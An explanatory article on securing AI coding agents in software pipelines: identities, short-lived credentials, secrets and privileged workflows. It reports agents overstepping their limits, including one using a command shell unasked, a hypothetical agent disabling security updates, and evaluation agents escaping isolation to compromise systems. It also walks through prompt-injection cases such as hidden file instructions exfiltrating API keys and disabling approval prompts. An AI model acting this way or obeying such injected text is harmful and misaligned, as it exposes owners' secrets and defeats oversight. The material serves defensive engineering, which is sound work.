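# Security by design for AI in software engineering: identities, secrets, inputs, model files and privileged workflows

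## AI systems in software engineering and what security by design means for them

Security by design means building protections into a product while engineers are still deciding how it will work, instead of adding them after something has gone wrong. In software engineering, that product is increasingly an agent, an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and can read files, run commands or call services until it has finished a task. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. Companies and open-source projects use agents to review proposed code, sort bug reports, repair failing builds, investigate outages and sometimes change production systems. These jobs create a security problem because the agent reads text that strangers can write, often on a machine that holds credentials.

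The practice is already common on GitHub, the main host of public code. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such agents, reports the results of a GitHub search in September 2026. The search found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Projects can use these ready-made components to call an agent automatically. The figures count files, so they include some projects several times, as well as workflows that nobody has triggered for months. But they exclude the private repositories in which most companies work.

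### From a pull request to a release

A repository stores a project's code, configuration and version history. On a public project, anyone can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to that code with a title and a description. When it is submitted, nobody with authority over the project has looked at the change, title or description.

The submission is an event that starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automation that builds, tests, publishes and deploys code. A workflow file in the repository lists which events start a job and what the job should do. The platform starts a runner, the machine or container that executes the job, and gives the job a token for acting on the repository. The token is a secret, a value that grants access to whoever holds it, and the project's permission settings determine what it can do. The job then copies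 the code onto the runner. In the setup that Isbarov and colleagues describe, the copy is the project's code with the stranger's changes already merged in, so any file the stranger added is now in the agent's working directory.

If the workflow calls an agent, the harness builds a prompt from the vendor's and the project's instructions, the pull request's title and description, and the changed code. It also loads any instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as guidance from the project's owner, even though a pull request can add or change those files. The model processes all this, issues tool calls to open more files or run the tests, and usually finishes by posting a public review comment.

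A maintainer or an automated process then merges the change, which triggers further jobs that build, sign, publish and deploy the package. These jobs need more powerful secrets than the review job did, such as a token that can publish a new version, a signing key and cloud credentials. An agent with permission to start them can use their privileges indirectly, even if its own container holds nothing of value. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes pipelines as "privilege amplification" mechanisms for this reason. Other projects may install the new version automatically, so an error in review can affect people who don't know about the pull request.

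### From a production error to a fix

The other route starts in production. Suppose a customer's request to an online shop contains a value that the checkout code cannot parse. The application fails and logs the time, the name of the failing function and, often, the value itself. Monitoring software gathers these log entries with metrics, traces and error reports (together, telemetry) and raises an alert when failures pass a threshold. The alert starts an agent, which reads the log entries around the failure, looks for similar ones, finds the function in the repository and drafts a fix. The fix goes back through the pipeline as a pull request. Some teams also let the agent roll back a release or change a setting directly.

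Part of a log's text comes from whoever sent the request, even though the log looks like internal data because the company's own software wrote it. An anonymous visitor to the shop can therefore supply text to an agent that has access to production, even without an account on the code host. Logs can also expose secrets to the agent. Goel gives the example of a pipeline tool that fails and prints an error message containing API keys, which the agent can then read and pass on.

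The table lists the points where agents commonly work. Their access varies with configuration, and the last column gives typical cases.

| Task | What the agent reads | Who can write it | What the agent may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a pull request | Title, description, changed code, instruction files | Anyone with an account | Repository token, commands on the runner, public comments |
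| Sorting bug reports | Issue text and comments | Anyone with an account | Repository token, labels, public comments |
| Repairing a build | Build output, test results, code from dependencies | Contributors and package authors | Write access to a branch |
| Preparing a release | Merged code, packages, release notes | Maintainers and suppliers | Publishing tokens, signing keys, deployment |
| Investigating an incident | Logs, alerts, traces | Anyone who can send the service a request | Production data, settings, rollback |

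### Prompt injection

Every row of that table contains untrusted input, meaning content that someone without authority over the system can write or influence. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. For example, an otherwise ordinary pull request description might contain a sentence telling the reviewing agent to approve the change or to include a credential in its review.

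A language model can follow instructions in a stranger's text because it receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text. The harness can mark where the owner's instructions stop and the stranger's text begins, but the model processes the marks and the text in the same way, by predicting what comes next. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an expert from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers train models to give some parts of the prompt priority, and this helps. Isbarov and colleagues note that the leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in pull request descriptions. However, training only makes models more likely to respect that priority, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats it.

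Early web applications had a similar weakness. They built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would execute. Prepared statements largely fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that language models have no such separation at their input. For this reason, NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends comparing a language model to an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the practical advice,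 which is to reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection instead of waiting for a fix, and to reconsider using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

Injected instructions can make a chatbot produce bad text, which its user can reject, but an agent can carry them out. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing a poisoned file of coding rules in five real codebases, giving two popular assistants (Cursor and GitHub Copilot) a normal task and recording which commands they executed. Across 314 hidden instructions, the success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models behind the assistants included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2025, so these percentages should not be taken as failure rates for current products. The results do show that text in a project file can lead an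 assistant to run commands on a developer's machine.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The damage an injection does depends on what the agent can do next. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a simple test called the "lethal trifecta". As Isbarov and colleagues summarise it, the danger arises when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The theft requires all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external channel sends that data to the attacker.

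An agent that reviews pull requests tends to have access to secrets, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. On a public project the code isn't secret, but the job's token and its API key for the model are. The agent has to read untrusted content to do its job, and it posts its reviews publicly. Engineers who block the runner's general internet access can easily miss that the agent could still leak secrets in those comments.

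The project could require a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues treat that as a different kind of deployment, because refusing approval stops the attack only by stopping the service, and an approved run is still exposed. A project that wants to review strangers' code automatically has to accept untrusted content, so the designer can only limit the system's access to private data and its outward channel.

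Willison's test is about data theft, so it is not a complete safety check. An injection can make a reviewing agent approve a flawed change without access to private data or any outward channel beyond the approval itself. It can also make an incident agent delete a table without either.

### The threat model

A threat model states who or what might cause harm and what they can already do. For agents in software engineering, the most obvious attacker to include is an outside contributor. Isbarov and colleagues assume someone who can only open pull requests, post comments and add files to a proposed branch. This person cannot push to the main branch or read the project's secrets, and has no administrator account. A visitor who writes into a log through a web form has even less access.

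A compromised supplier is better placed to attack a project, because the project has chosen to install what the supplier provides. Agents add to the number of suppliers, since besides ordinary packages they use model files, downloadable "skills" (files of instructions for particular tasks) and MCP servers, programs that give an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a criminal group, tracked by Google as UNC6780, that has compromised open-source packages on a large scale and whose malware plants files in the hidden folders that AI coding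 assistants use.

The same group's attacks show that an attacker with stolen credentials does not need to fool a model. According to Coker's account of Google's findings, the group's malware extracted tokens from the memory of GitHub runners and used them to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks. The group also collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, adds that theft is easier when an agent's keys never change or when several agents share them. Anyone using a stolen key appears in the logs as the trusted agent, which delays discovery.

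An agent can also err or exceed its task with no attacker involved. Goel calls such agents "benign but fallible" and tested one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Given a task that needed only the tools for reading and writing files, the agent used the far more powerful command shell in four of ten runs, although nobody had deceived it. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case with worse consequences, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart.

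*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" (SI for super intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

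It may no longer be safe to assume that agents are "benign but fallible". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced model safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. Goel's threat model also assumes that the surrounding infrastructure works as designed, but an agent that can find flaws in its own sandbox undermines that assumption. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned of this possibility in August 2026. Controls should therefore be designed to stop a prohibited action whatever its cause, whether an injected sentence, a misunderstanding or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

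### What governments mean by security by design

The official idea of security by design predates AI agents. *Secure by Design*, a programme of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), asks technology companies to treat their customers' security as a core business requirement and to reduce exploitable flaws during design, before a product reaches the market. CISA argues that consumers and small organisations have carried too much of the security burden and producers too little. It says products should be secure as delivered, with features such as multi-factor authentication and logging at no extra charge. More than 200 software makers have signed the accompanying pledge, which commits them to a good-faith effort.

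*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which NCSC and CISA published with 21 partner bodies in 2023, applies security by design to AI. The reasoning is that users seldom have the visibility or expertise to assess the AI components they depend on, so the provider of a component should take responsibility for security outcomes further down the supply chain. The most secure setting should be the default, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. If an AI component can trigger actions such as amending files, the provider should restrict which actions it can trigger. The provider has to tell users about any remaining risk.

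It can be hard to say who the provider is in a pipeline, because several parties build the system. One company trains the model, the same company or another publishes the component that calls it, and the project's maintainers write the workflow file that sets which events start the agent and what its token can do. According to the guidelines, a simple division into provider and user is becoming uncommon. Their logic suggests that each party is responsible to the next, so the vendor is responsible for shipping narrow default permissions, and the maintainers are responsible for what their workflow can do to everyone who installs the package.

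The 2026 documents are more specific about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want systems to fail safe by default, so that an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a person. Under their guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and agents must not be able to change their own privileges. In interim advice of August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Mascellino's report also lists network access that is denied by default where possible, a distinct identity for each agent and the ability to halt an agent immediately. For an agent, security by design therefore means that the maker is responsible for putting limits outside the model, before the first run, and starting from the narrowest setting.

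The six agencies' May 2026 guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with current practice. An agent with write access to a widely used library does not easily fit that description, and the number of workflow files on GitHub suggests that many projects have adopted agents without waiting for the standards to mature.

### Four principles behind the controls

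Government guidance sets out what a system should achieve but leaves much of the engineering open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses some of that engineering with principles from decades of work on operating systems. It divides a system into an untrusted part and a trusted computing base, the components on which security depends. The trusted base includes the sandbox, the security policy and a reference monitor, which is a component outside the model that checks every protected action against the policy before it happens. The paper treats the model as untrusted, which departs from the field's usual emphasis on making models robust.

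Least privilege means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For example, an agent that only writes review comments should have a token that can read the code and post comments, but not push or merge.

Complete mediation requires the reference monitor to check every request, with no way to bypass it. A gateway meets this requirement if it looks up the agent's permissions on each tool call. If a system instead checks permissions only at startup and reuses the result, an attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the outdated "allow" decision, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe.

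Tamper resistance means that nothing on the untrusted side can alter the parts that enforce the rules. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that violated this principle. Instructions hidden in source files could make the assistant edit the code editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. A tamper-resistant design keeps approval settings where the agent cannot change them.

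Secure information flow governs where data may go after an agent has legitimately read it. A policy might let the agent open a configuration file that contains an API key but block any comment or network request that would carry the key out. The position paper describes a case in Anthropic's Claude Code where this protection was missing. Hidden text in a code file led the agent to read API keys and send them out inside a network address lookup, using a diagnostic command that the tool had wrongly exempted from human approval. Secure information flow is probably the hardest of the four principles to apply to agents, because anything a model writes may draw on anything it has read.

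All of them require a policy that correctly states what the agent may do. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions once. A general-purpose agent takes its tasks in ordinary language and needs different permissions for each request, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to turn such requests into rules that a machine can enforce. Permissions are somewhat easier to define for pipelines. A job that reviews pull requests does much the same thing every time, so its owner can list most of its permissions in advance.

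## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

A pipeline's owner can list what a review job may do, but a reference monitor can enforce the list only if it can identify which job is making a request. The job therefore needs an identity, a way to prove it (authentication) and a rule that links that identity to permissions (authorisation). The quickest way to set up an agent is to run it under an existing identity instead of giving it its own.

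### Three ways to give an agent authority

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing build. In the simplest setup, the agent uses the developer's login. It can then do anything the developer can, which may include merging code and opening the customer database, although the repair needs only a few files and a branch. The logs also record the agent's actions under the developer's name, so if a table disappears, nobody can tell from the logs whether the developer or the agent deleted it.

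A shared service account, such as a "build-bot" login for all automated jobs, separates machines from people, but it needs the combined permissions of all its jobs. An agent that only labels bug reports may therefore hold a key that can deploy to production. The logs show that build-bot acted, but not which agent used the account or who started that agent. Replacing the key is also awkward because every job still using the old one stops working.

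Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity and use authority that the developer delegates for the task. Its account might be able to read the repository and push to a single branch, while the logs record both the agent and the developer. An administrator can disable the agent without locking anyone else out. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* similarly recommends giving each MCP server a dedicated, narrowly scoped credential instead of the developer's own. Separate identities add administrative work, because someone has to create, review and eventually delete them.

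The choice matters most when someone tricks the agent. The standard example of such a "confused deputy" is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and it wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

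An agent that reviews pull requests is in the same position as the compiler. It acts on a stranger's text using a token, and the code host checks only the token. If the stranger's text misleads an agent that uses the developer's login, the stranger gains all of the developer's permissions and the developer looks responsible. If the agent uses an account shared by several jobs, the stranger gains the permissions of all those jobs. If the agent has its own identity, the damage is limited to what its one job is allowed to do, and investigators know which job to examine.

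A service can go further and allow an action only if both the agent and the person it works for have permission. That would have protected the billing file, but it is a weaker defence against prompt injection. When a developer starts an agent and a stranger's text redirects it, the service still attributes the agent's requests to the developer.

### Workload identity federation, step by step

An agent with its own identity needs a way to prove it. It could use a key stored in the pipeline's settings, but anyone who copies the key can use it too. Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with signed statements that the cloud service accepts from the platform running the pipeline, usually through OpenID Connect (OIDC).

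Package registries, the services that distribute software packages, call their version trusted publishing. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, the documentation of the main JavaScript registry, PyPI (for Python) and RubyGems offer it as well. The project's owner first registers a rule, for example that the workflow file `release.yml` in a certain repository may publish a certain package. Each run then works as follows:

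1. The job requests an identity token from the platform. On GitHub, it can do this only if the workflow file grants the permission.
2. The platform creates a token containing claims, which are statements about the job such as its repository, branch and workflow file. The token also has an expiry time and an audience, the service that should accept it. The platform signs it with a private key that the job never sees.
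3. The job sends the token to the cloud service or registry.
4. The service checks the signature with the platform's public key, checks the expiry time and audience, and compares the claims with the owner's rule.
5. If everything matches, the service returns a short-lived credential for the permitted actions.

Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them* describes the resulting npm credential as lasting minutes and working for a single package. The PyPI equivalent expires after at most 15 minutes, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*.

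GitHub signs tokens for every project it hosts, including an attacker's, so a valid signature proves little by itself. Comparing the token's claims with the rule excludes other projects. The audience check stops a service that receives a token from presenting it somewhere else. GitHub (2025) added a `check_run_id` claim, which helps trace a request back to a particular run.

A trusted publishing rule can still be too loose, as in the compromise of more than 30 Red Hat packages on npm described in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026). The registry accepted the right workflow filename from any branch, so the attacker could publish from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch. The identity token includes the branch, but npm's default configuration does not require a particular one (Arrange Act Assert, *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked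 the npm snapshot-branch attacks*). Maintainers can close this gap by adding a GitHub environment, which is a named group of deployment settings, to the rule and restricting which branches may use it. An environment can also require a person's approval.

Pull requests from outside contributors normally cannot obtain identity tokens, even when they trigger a workflow that requests one. PyPI's documentation describes an exception, the `pull_request_target` event, which runs a workflow with the main project's privileges. GitHub announced that it would block this event by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless an applicable policy allows it.

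Federation also has practical limits. npm supports it only on cloud-hosted runners, and a job that installs private packages still needs a stored token to read them. npm does not check a rule when the maintainer saves it, so a typo shows up only when a release fails. More importantly, old publishing tokens keep working until the maintainers disallow or revoke them, so someone could still steal and use a token left in a project's settings after the project adopts trusted publishing.

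### How much a short lifetime helps

npm now caps new tokens with write access at 90 days, according to OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*. Suppose a thief steals such a token at a random moment in its life, and nobody notices the theft. If every moment is equally likely, the average time left is half the lifetime:

| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Compared with the 90-day token |
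|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days (64,800 minutes) | – |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,160 times shorter |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8,640 times shorter |

Short-lived credentials are also harder to steal in the first place, since no copy sits in the project's settings between jobs.

But shortening a credential's lifetime by a factor of 2,160 does not reduce the damage by the same factor, because some attacks take only minutes. Tokens that expire within an hour are almost useless to a thief who sells them or needs a few days to work out what they give access to, but they offer much less protection against an automated attack. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker used a trusted publishing pipeline to release 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Even a credential that expired after 15 minutes would have given the attacker enough time.

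Expiry does not prevent misuse inside the running job. An injected instruction takes effect while the agent is working and its credential is meant to be valid, so the agent can misuse the credential without stealing it. If the job can request identity tokens, it can also replace an expired credential with a new one. The request has a genuine signature and the correct repository and workflow, so it passes the cloud service's checks.

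PyPI's documentation warns that weaknesses in a trusted workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". On GitHub, it recommends a separate publishing job that only fetches the finished files and uploads them. The build runs in another job, without access to the publishing identity. An agent should also run outside the publishing job, and its own job should keep the model from seeing any credentials the agent still needs.

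### Recording both the user and the agent

A pipeline's identity token identifies a job, but it does not show that a particular developer delegated authority to the agent. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard, provides a way to record that delegation. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password.

In a typical exchange, the harness sends two tokens to an authorisation server, one for the developer and one for the agent. The server verifies them and checks whether this agent may act for this developer. It then issues a new token that names the developer as its subject and the agent in a separate "actor" claim. A code host that receives the token can let the agent open pull requests for the developer but not merge them, and can log both names.

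If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, another exchange can make the second agent the current actor and keep the first in a nested claim. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor; earlier actors are informational only. Before issuing the new token, the authorisation server must therefore enforce any rule about who may pass work to whom.

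RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, makes the agent's own token optional. Without it, the server can issue a token that makes the agent indistinguishable from the developer, which the standard calls impersonation. A company that adopts token exchange can therefore still be unable to tell the agent's actions from the developer's, as with a borrowed login. To avoid this, it has to require the actor claim, which identifies the agent, and make its services log that claim.

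Agents that run on a company's own servers need another source of identity, because no pipeline platform issues them one. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives each program an ID made up of the organisation's trust domain and a path, such as `/agents/incident`. SPIRE, which implements the standard, runs a helper on each machine. When a program requests its identity, the helper checks properties such as its user account or container against a register. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token, without needing an existing secret to request it.

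A SPIFFE identity describes the program, not its current task. Two sessions of the same agent in identical containers have the same ID unless the operator registers them separately. To know which developer started which session, an operator also needs token exchange or a similar record.

### Standards for agent identity

These standards were not written specifically for AI agents, and the US standards agency NIST is still working out how to apply them. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to gather views on a possible project. The project would aim to demonstrate how existing identity standards and practices work with agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*.

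*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. By mid-November, NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NIST was still taking comments on a rolling basis and had not yet drafted a project description, so companies deploying agents now can't wait for a finished NIST design.

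The responses give some idea of where the gaps are. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which covers a related NIST consultation, found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In its comment on the concept paper, the voice-security company Pindrop supports using OAuth, OIDC and SPIFFE, and says the main difficulty is keeping actions that agents take on people's behalf attributable and verifiable.

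The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1 and recommends that agent software identify itself through a published metadata document. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that the same release deprecated the older method, in which software registered itself automatically with each authorisation server.

According to the playbook, MCP has required each token to be bound to one audience since mid-2025. This protects against a version of the confused deputy problem. Without the audience check, a malicious MCP server could take the token an agent sends it and present it to another server, which would treat the request as the agent's.

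*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an extension from June 2026 that lets a company's central identity provider grant access to approved servers. Long tasks remain awkward because an agent may keep working for hours after its user has left. The Agentic AI Foundation points to refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. But refresh tokens need stronger protection than short-lived access tokens, because a stolen refresh token can cancel much of the benefit of the short lifetime.

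MCP's rules also leave out the common case of a server that communicates directly with an agent on the same machine. A draft that the Model Context Protocol project published before the July release made authorisation optional and applied the OAuth procedure only to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A local server instead takes its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A developer in a hurry can easily put a personal key there, and the agent is then using the developer's login again. AWS's advice about dedicated credentials is therefore particularly useful for local servers.

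### When any GitHub App counted as an authorised user

Anthropic's Claude Code Action normally runs only if the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found a flaw in this check, described in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026). The check passed every GitHub App, a type of account for automated software, regardless of the app's permissions.

Anyone can create a GitHub App and use it to open an issue on any public repository, even one that has never installed the app. The developers had apparently assumed that apps were trustworthy because a project's administrators install them. A stranger could therefore use an app to start an agent that was supposed to handle only trusted text. One of the action's two modes had a second check that required a human account, but the other, agent mode, did not.

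RyotaK showed that instructions in such an issue could make the agent reveal the values its job used to request identity tokens. An attacker could then use those values to get an identity token and exchange it at Anthropic's server for one with write access to the repository's code and workflows. The exchange worked as intended, but the earlier check had let the wrong person start the job. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action for every project that used it.

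RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human-account check to agent mode. This was the right fix, but it checks only who starts the job, and someone else may have written the text the agent reads. RyotaK also showed that an attacker who gained permission to edit issues could change a trusted user's issue before the agent fetched it. In response, Anthropic made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

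Even that is hard to implement correctly. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a flaw in a later version, 1.0.185, where the permission check and the cutoff time for comments referred to different events. As a result, someone with a triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could add text after the authorisation. A sound check has to connect the authorised person, the event and the exact text the agent receives. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises projects against opening these workflows to users without write access.

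### When an identity depended on a reusable name

An attacker could exploit the npm flaw that became public in October 2026 without deceiving an agent or stealing a credential. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the GitHub repository by its owner and name, which can become available again after someone renames, transfers or deletes the repository. Whoever claimed the old name could add a workflow file with the expected filename and receive permission to publish the package.

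GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent numeric ID and includes both in its identity tokens. But The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm did not check these IDs until the first successful publish from the repository, so the flaw affected configurations that maintainers had created but never used. Golan Myers of Bloom Security, which found the flaw, compared npm's check to a lock that recognises an address but not the owner, so the next occupant gets the key.

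Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom's researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. The hijacked release still had a valid provenance record, which correctly named the attacker's repository. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

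GitHub, which owns npm, announced its fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new configuration now expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first successful publish binds it to the repository's permanent identity. This greatly shortens, but does not eliminate, the period in which npm relies on a name. Maintainers who set up publishing long before a release now have to do it again. npm also now rejects identity tokens from jobs triggered by issue comments.

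Other services have had the same problem. GitHub (2026) explained in April that the standard subject claim in its tokens, which cloud providers use to recognise a repository, contained only names, so a new owner of a recycled name could have gained access to the previous owner's cloud resources. Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 18 June 2026 have permanent IDs in the claim, but other repositories keep the old format until their owners opt in. PyPI warns of a similar weakness with GitLab, another code host. If someone deletes a GitLab account and another person registers the same name, PyPI accepts the new account's tokens unless maintainers remove the old publishing rule.

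## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Even an agent with its own narrow identity needs credentials, and an agent that can read a credential can leak it. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes how the company secures its own agent workflows, explains that everything in a job on a GitHub runner normally runs in a single trust domain. Every process on the machine, including the agent, can read the environment variables and configuration files that hold the keys for the model and for MCP servers.

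### Where a secret can be

| Location | How the secret gets there | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The workflow passes a secret to the job, and each program hands its variables to the programs it starts | Leave the secret out of the job, or start the agent's commands with a cleaned set of variables |
| Memory of other processes | The harness or an MCP server uses a key while it runs | Run those processes in a different container from the agent |
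| Checkout credentials | The step that copies the code onto the runner saves its token for later | Turn off saved credentials |
| Configuration files | Developers and tools store keys for clouds, registries and MCP servers | Give the agent only the source files it needs |
| Build output | A build prints a key or packs it into a file | Build without secrets, and upload only named files |
| The prompt | The agent opens a file or receives a tool result that contains a key | Keep the key outside the agent's container, and redact text before sending it |
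| The model provider's transcripts | The harness sends the prompt to the provider, which may store it | Keep the key out of the prompt, and revoke any key that gets in |

One secret is often in several of these places. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly study by a company that sells secret-detection software, analyzes data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages and searched each machine for credentials. The 6,943 infected machines held 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked when GitGuardian checked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The problem is not limited to laptops, since 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners. The malware searched only some locations, so the true numbers are probably higher.

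An agent can leak any key it can read, so making files read-only does not help. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files to exclude, including `.env` files, cloud credentials, package registry settings and private keys. MCP configuration files belong on the list too. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when detected. It partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to put a key directly into the file.

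Sometimes the secret is in the code itself. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that reviews a company's private code may find credentials in its working directory even if the job was given none. If someone removes them from the current version, they remain in the project's history. GitHub's checkout step copies only one commit by default, which keeps most of that history off the runner, but other people can still retrieve it, so the owner also has to replace the secret.

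Transcripts are the hardest copies of a secret to clean up. Whatever the agent reads can become part of its next prompt, which the harness sends to the model provider. Destroying the runner doesn't delete the provider's copy. A company can choose a provider that deletes transcripts quickly, but it should still revoke any working key that has been in a prompt.

### Withholding secrets from the job

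The strongest control is to leave the secret out of the agent's job. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a stored secret only if the workflow file explicitly refers to it. A job that reviews code doesn't need a publishing token, so its workflow file shouldn't mention one. Maintainers can also attach a secret to an environment that requires approval, so that a job can't read the secret until a reviewer approves the job.

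Whether a job receives secrets also depends on the event that starts it. A stranger normally proposes a change from a fork, a separate copy of the repository under the stranger's account. By default, GitHub gives no secrets to a job started by an ordinary pull request from a fork, but the privileged `pull_request_target` event is again the exception. GitHub (2026) warned in June that if a job started by this event copies and runs the stranger's code, that code can use the main repository's token and secrets.

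Version 7 of GitHub's checkout step refuses to fetch a fork's code in these jobs unless the maintainer opts out. GitHub scheduled the same protection for 16 July 2026 in older supported versions. Projects that pin the step to an exact version have to upgrade it themselves. The protection doesn't cover code that a script fetches without the checkout step, or jobs started by issue comments. It also doesn't stop an injection in a pull request's title, which can reach an agent even when none of the fork's code is on the runner.

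Maintainers often choose the privileged event because an agent without any secrets cannot call a commercial model. GitHub's settings have also made it hard to give an agent just one key. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) described secrets as scoped to a repository or an organisation, and announced a feature that would bind them to particular branches, environments or workflows. A modified workflow would then receive no credential. GitHub aimed to make the feature generally available in about six months.

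### Credentials that the checkout step leaves behind

A job can hold a credential that its workflow file never mentions. The checkout step needs a token to copy the code, normally the one that GitHub issues to every job. The step then saves the token so that later commands can use it to fetch or push code. GitHub's *Checkout v7*, the step's documentation, shows that saving the token is still the default. A cleanup step deletes the token at the end of the job, after the agent has finished its work.

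Older versions of the checkout step saved the token in a configuration file inside the repository folder. Anyone who uploaded the whole folder as a build artifact, a file that a job stores for later download, published the token with it. *Case 06* in the documentation of sisakulint, a tool that checks workflow files, describes this leak. Since version 6, the checkout step has put the token in a separate temporary file. This should protect an uploaded folder, but an agent on the same runner may still be able to open the temporary file. The agent may not need to open it, because Git commands still use the token automatically.

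The fix is to set `persist-credentials` to `false`. An agent that only reads code and returns a review still works with this setting. If a later step needs to push a change, the maintainer must give that step its own credential, which takes more work but makes clear which step can write to the repository. The setting does not remove tokens that the workflow supplies in other ways or protect the key that the harness uses to call the model.

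### Following a model call through a credential proxy

An agent needs a paid model service, but it doesn't need to hold the key. A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's container that adds the key to requests on the agent's behalf. Suppose an agent has just read a pull request and the harness asks the model what to do next. In GitHub's design, described in *API Proxy Sidecar* and *Under the hood*, the call works roughly as follows:

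1. Before the agent starts, the workflow gives the model key to the proxy, which runs in its own container. The agent's container receives the proxy's address.
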